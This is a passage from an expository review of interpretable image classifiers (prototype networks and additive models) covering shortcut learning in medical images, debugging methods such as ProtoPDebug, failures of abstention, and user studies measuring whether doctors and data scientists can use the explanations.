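PIP-Net does not train well on every medical task. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which introduces a competing design, reports that on chest X-rays with 14 possible labels, PIP-Net produced usable predictions for only two, "no finding" (AUROC 0.84) and "support devices" (0.61). This may be partly because PIP-Net's standard training assumes one correct class per image, while a chest X-ray can show several conditions.

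### Switching off a prototype

About half of the benign images in the skin collection show coloured markers for calibrating the camera, and none of the malignant ones do, a known flaw that lets a model classify images by the markers instead of the lesions. Nauta and colleagues found 43 prototypes that often responded to the markers. They set the weights of these prototypes to zero, which resembles flattening a curve in an additive model, and did not retrain the network. The table shows the percentage of images each version classified correctly.

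| Test images | Original | Prototypes switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Malignant | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a marker pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Benign, with a marker | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without a marker | 95.6 | 93.8 |

Pasting a marker beside a cancer made the original network miss the cancer in nine cases out of ten. Switching off the 43 marker-related prototypes almost completely removed this effect, but raised false alarms on benign lesions without markers from 4.4% to 6.2%. The team counted a prototype as marker-related if as few as 20% of its matches overlapped a marker, so some of the 43 probably also responded to useful signs.

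This repair worked much better than the one in the stop-sign experiment. Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer as a next step, but retraining on the same skin images could bring the shortcut back, as happened with the stop signs.

The researchers knew about the markers in advance and had outlines of them, which made the prototypes easy to find. The hip X-rays are better evidence that reading prototypes can reveal an unexpected shortcut. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 responded only to a view that staff take in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. These patients often have a broken hip, so the view predicts fractures well. But the doctor already knows the patient cannot move and wants to know what the bone looks like.

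When the team switched off those 20 prototypes, about half of the images with that view scored zero for both classes. The network had relied entirely on the view for these patients, and switching off the prototypes did not teach it to use other features.

### Marking what to forget and what to keep

Retraining can supply the missing knowledge, but the network may learn the same shortcut again. ProtoPDebug tries to prevent this. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, describe a cycle of inspection and retraining:

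1. The software shows a person each prototype with the training images that activate it most.
2. The person marks matches that rely on something irrelevant, and can also mark good ones.
3. The software cuts out those parts of the images and stores them as forbidden or approved examples.
4. The network trains further, with a penalty if its prototypes resemble forbidden examples and a reward if they resemble approved ones.
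5. The cycle repeats until the person finds nothing more to forbid.

One correction can apply to many images. In a test with five bird species, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of three. Three forbidden examples, one per colour, were enough to raise the network's test score to that of a network trained without the squares. IAIA-BL's marking penalty did not fully solve the problem, even with markings on every training image. However, the comparison used the penalty strength that Barnett and colleagues had chosen for mammograms, and other settings gave inconsistent results.

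Correcting the network's reliance on natural backgrounds took more work. After the person forbade it from using tree branches to identify one species, it used a chain instead. Two rounds of corrections raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.62 and the share of activation on the birds from 68% to 88%.

Bontempelli and colleagues also trained the network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where labels and other signs of how the image was taken can reveal the diagnosis. They tested it on images from different collections. Corrections raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor. If this is the usual F1 score for the positive class, calling every patient positive would have scored 0.51.

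### Irrelevant and duplicate prototypes

All these corrections depend on a person being able to tell good prototypes from bad ones. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) measured prototype quality against radiologists' markings instead of relying on a few selected pictures. They trained three networks on whole mammograms. One of them, BRAIxProtoPNet++, adds a second network that processes the entire image, and takes every prototype from a different training image. The table gives averages over three training runs on a public collection of 3,103 mammograms.

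| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Relevant prototypes | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| Best matches showing the same type of abnormality | 37% | 22% | 31% |
| Share of 132 kinds of abnormality covered | 12% | 25% | 10% |

The best black boxes reached an AUROC of 0.80 on these images, so the prototype networks came fairly close. On a Chinese collection, BRAIxProtoPNet++ had the highest score, 0.86 against 0.84 for the best black box. The prototypes were much less impressive. About two-thirds failed a relevance test that required only one of a prototype's ten best-matching patches to cover the centre of a marked abnormality.

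Even the relevant prototypes were hard to label. The fourth row gives the number of a relevant prototype's ten best matches that showed its most common type of abnormality, either a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit). ProtoPNet had the best result, at fewer than four of the ten. Several of ProtoPNet's prototypes on the Chinese images showed the same chest muscle. All three networks also had prototypes for normal tissue or the black area around the breast.

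A prototype outside the marked area isn't always a mistake, because healthy-looking tissue may be reasonable evidence against cancer. Similarly, PIP-Net uses a prototype of the ankle joint as evidence for "no fracture". The black area around the breast contains no tissue, yet Pathak and colleagues found that prototypes for background and edges could have nonzero weights and so affect the prediction.

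IAIA-BL had an easier task because it received an image cropped around a mass that a radiologist had already found. Its 94% therefore doesn't show that prototypes would find the right place in a whole mammogram.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar images

PIP-Net is designed to detect images unlike those it was trained on. If it finds no relevant prototype, every class should score close to zero, and the network can abstain. In its developers' test, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, a network trained on cats and dogs accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

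Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this behaviour with medical versions of PIP-Net. Their networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, even with more favourable thresholds, and never abstained as intended. This shows that the safeguard can fail in medicine, where a hospital might rely on it. It doesn't show that the published figures were wrong, because the training images differed from those in the original test.

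This may be because PIP-Net's scores at each location add up to 1, so even a patch of feathers has to match some prototype. The network abstains only if all the matching prototypes have weights at or near zero for every class. Its standard training doesn't use unfamiliar images to teach it to make such matches.

### Tests with doctors

Better prototypes don't necessarily lead to better diagnoses. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that the computer-aided detection systems then in wide use had not improved breast cancer diagnosis. When they asked radiologists to estimate the chance of malignancy, the radiologists' AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for IAIA-BL. The radiologists had more information about the patients but worked on ordinary monitors, and they did not see the network's output.

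Barnett and colleagues proposed studies in which radiologists read mammograms with IAIA-BL's help, but did not carry one out. Pathak and colleagues also left expert evaluation to future work. The trauma surgeon in the PIP-Net study helped judge the prototypes, but the study did not measure whether seeing the prototypes helps doctors find more fractures or skin cancers.

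## What people can do with these explanations

According to *Keeping Parts Honest*, fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test explanations on the people who are supposed to use them. The existing tests of prototype networks and additive models measure how much people believe a model or are willing to act on its predictions (trust), how well they tell right predictions from wrong ones (error detection), and how well they can work out what the model will predict (simulatability). An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, someone may correctly guess a model's answer without noticing that the answer is wrong.

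### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021; appeared at a conference in 2022) compares four ways of explaining an image classifier's predictions, using 19 online studies with 950 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary network. The other three are built into the model: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, and BagNet, which scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores.

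In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four candidate species side by side and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names in both tasks, so participants had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge. The table gives the results for bird photographs. Its last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

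| Method | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Right species picked from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Participants believed most of the right predictions, but also about 60% of the wrong ones on average. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an answer one already has in mind. ProtoPNet's explanations helped participants most in telling right predictions from wrong ones, but they still believed more than half of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones.

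HIVE can't show how much of this belief came from the explanations. Without species names, a version with no explanation would have given participants nothing to judge, so the researchers compared the results with guessing instead. Some participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right.

People still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars.

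### Picking the right species

Across all versions of the distinction task, participants picked the right answer about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Grad-CAM, the only post-hoc method, did best on birds the model had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, participants who saw Grad-CAM's heat maps found the right species only 26.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, but they could identify the species the model had chosen 53.6% of the time.

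Kim and colleagues didn't run the distinction task on wrong predictions by ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. When a model is right, the species it predicts is the correct one, so participants can choose correctly just by working out what the model predicted. HIVE's evidence on error detection for the two prototype networks therefore comes from the agreement task.

Both networks' explanations also had to be heavily simplified before people could do the tasks. Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical details from ProtoPNet's explanations and focused on pairs of matching patches. The ProtoPNet studies still took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as those on Grad-CAM.

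ProtoTree's full tree overwhelmed people in early trials. In the main study, participants made only the last two decisions, by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. Their accuracy was 33.8%, not far above guessing. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly, so they understood how decision trees work, and the difficulty was probably in judging the prototypes.

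*Keeping Parts Honest* reports a later pilot study with 33 people. The study followed HIVE's method and included photographs that the models got wrong. It compared Grad-CAM, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and the researchers' own IsoPartFormer, which processes each part of a bird separately. Participants also guessed which species the model had chosen.

| Method | Right species, all photographs (%) | Right species, model correct (%) | Model's choice guessed (%) |
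|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 57.1 | 51.5 |

IsoPartFormer came first in every column, but the percentages are consistent with just 99 answers per method, or three per person. If so, it led Grad-CAM by three answers in finding the right species. The researchers report a statistically significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. The methods' explanations also look different, so the pilot can't show that processing the parts separately is what helped.

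The figures also suggest that the models were right on about half the photographs. On the other half, participants would have identified the right species roughly 20% to 32% of the time, depending on the method, which is close to guessing. IsoPartFormer may make a model's choices easier to anticipate, but the pilot gives little reason to think it helps people correct the model's mistakes.

### Do the matches look alike?

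HIVE's participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the patch it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, which is close to no relationship. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found no significant relationship, but their p-values are consistent with a comparison of only about ten items, too few to detect a moderate relationship. The ProtoTree result supports Hoffmann and colleagues' argument that networks and people judge similarity differently.

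Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to HIVE. It tested only two prototype networks, both on birds, and relied on rating scales that different people may use differently. It displayed patches as rectangles, which can include part of a bird even when the activation map points to the background. It also grouped the prototypes by species and hid the activation values, which the networks use to decide.

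Hiding the values probably made it harder for people to guess the model's choice. Showing them would help less with detecting errors, because a network can give high values to a wrong answer.

Davoodi and colleagues recruited online workers to compare six prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They replaced the rectangles with outlines around the strongest activation and asked simpler questions. In one test, participants chose the better of two prototypes, imagining someone pointing at the marked area and saying that the picture shows a bird because of this part. In another, they saw two pairs, each a prototype and the patch matched to it, and chose the pair whose halves were more alike. A second version of each of these two tests also allowed the answers "both" and "none". In a third test, participants guessed the model's choice from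 its ten most active prototypes.

The table shows the results for the "both" and "none" versions, then for the guessing test. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype move relative to one another, and SPARROW trains prototypes to be narrower and more distinct.

| Network | Prototypes accepted (%) | Matches accepted as similar (%) | Model's choice guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
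| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

TesNet did best on the first two tests. Its prototypes almost always showed a sensible part of the animal or car, but participants judged fewer than half of its matches to be similar. ProtoPNet came second on matches, ahead of several later designs meant to improve on it.

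The low figures for matches may be partly due to the test. Participants were told to choose the more similar of two matches, so they could pass over a reasonable match when it appeared beside a better one. Also, the outlines came from activation maps, which can mark the wrong part of a photograph.

Davoodi and colleagues offer a more basic explanation. A network can classify a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if a person would see no likeness. With just one prototype for each of seven animal classes, TesNet was still about 88% accurate, although its prototypes bore little resemblance to the patches they matched.

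### Guessing the model's choice

The guessing test in which ProtoPNet got 96% was easier than the tasks in HIVE, where all the results were much lower. Each prototype came with a number for its class and a percentage for its relative strength, so participants could add up the evidence for each class without looking at the pictures. The result shows that people understand the final sum, but gives little evidence of whether they understand the similarities that go into it.

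The researchers also used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes led to the same prediction as the full set. For ProtoPool, the top ten did so for only 12% of predictions on birds, and 100 of its 202 prototypes did so for 39%. Sharing prototypes between species therefore seems to make a single prediction harder to follow.

ProtoTree has no result for this test because its tree doesn't fit the format. Davoodi and colleagues cite HIVE as evidence that people can follow the tree structure. HIVE's participants could follow a simple example, but they did no better than chance when they judged ProtoTree's own predictions.

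Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily change how people use the model. *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people could more easily predict the output of models with few features but were no more willing to follow them. Showing people how the model worked could even make them more likely to follow its mistakes, because it gave them too much to take in.

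### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

In 2020, Kaur and colleagues had eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used InterpretML's additive model, and the other five used SHAP plots of LightGBM, a black box of about the same accuracy. Three of the researchers, Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins and Rich Caruana, had helped to develop InterpretML.

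The researchers had planted faults in the data. They replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the age plot. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike, although additive curves are supposed to make such faults easy to find, as with the drop at 332 in the intensive-care data. One participant who used the additive model wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

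Few participants noticed other faults either. Three saw that two features recorded the same information about education, and one saw that three job categories all meant federal employees. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

A survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools more systematically. Those who saw the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly and found the task less demanding than those who saw SHAP. But the two tools explained different models, so the plots may not account for the whole difference.

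About half of the participants saw tampered plots, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially if they used the additive plots. But few voiced suspicion, and the tampering had no significant effect on how ready they thought the model was for deployment. About two-thirds of all survey participants rated it favourably for deployment.

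Across both tools combined, only 1.9% of participants could accurately explain the score axis on the single-feature plots, and 47.6% misunderstood it completely. Some thought it showed the model's prediction. On an additive classifier's curve, the axis shows a contribution to the log-odds, so anyone who reads it as a probability will misjudge the size of every effect.

People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests that the plots can help readers detect errors if they understand them, although experienced people may also be more cautious in general.

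### Doctors agree on the shapes but not on what to keep

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked whether doctors could review such a model before a hospital used it. They trained an additive model to predict deaths in intensive care and showed eight of its 68 curves and heat maps to twelve doctors at a German university hospital. Four of the eight agreed with medical knowledge, and the other four contradicted it.

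The doctors had no experience with additive models and watched a ten-minute introductory video. They read 91% of individual values correctly. They also correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the shapes, such as whether 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than 30. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Specialists scored 89% and junior doctors 78%.

The doctors then decided which curves and heat maps they would include in the model. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some accepted most of the curves and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others accepted only what matched their medical knowledge. The researchers had expected low agreement because the question left much room for interpretation.

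Agreement this low is a problem for the kind of editing that repaired the pneumonia model. The asthma effect was an easy case because it plainly contradicted medical knowledge. For less obvious curves, the finished model could depend heavily on which doctor reviews it.

The doctors complained most often about faint heat maps and curves where a small change in a measurement makes the risk jump. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) study how the shape of a curve, including its number of peaks and dips, affects the mental effort of reading it.

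Keeping the model small enough to review also reduced its accuracy. The version for the doctors had 34 features and an AUROC of 0.850. A version with 714 features reached 0.872, but a reviewer would have had to check 714 curves as well as the heat maps.

### Clinicians working with prototypes

In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated ProtoPNet's prototypes for three-dimensional breast X-rays. They generally found the benign prototypes more clinically acceptable than the malignant ones. Their ratings are useful feedback on the prototypes, but they don't measure whether the prototypes lead to better diagnoses.

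Prototypes can influence a diagnosis. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* describes a malignant lesion on a breast ultrasound that the model correctly rated as high-risk. After seeing the prediction and prototypes, seven of nine readers moved towards a diagnosis of cancer. This one case can't show whether the readers would have resisted a wrong prediction.

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with the help of a network that scores visual attributes and shows a prototype for each one. They saw the prediction alone, with the attribute scores, or with both the scores and the prototypes. According to *Proto-Caps*, the explanations made their diagnoses more accurate when the model was right but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when the model was wrong.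 The radiologists found the explanations helpful and close to their own way of deciding.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured trust separately from reliance, which is how far people move towards the model's answer. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first without help, then with the model's estimates, and finally with prototype explanations as well.

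The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 days with the explanations, but this further drop was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. However, they don't normally estimate age by eye, and they might rely on a model less in a task they were trained for.

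The explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model. Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often clinicians relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were, or ignored it when it was less accurate. The rate was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was not a significant difference either.

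Participants varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with the explanations than without them. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but experience, age and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who these participants would be.
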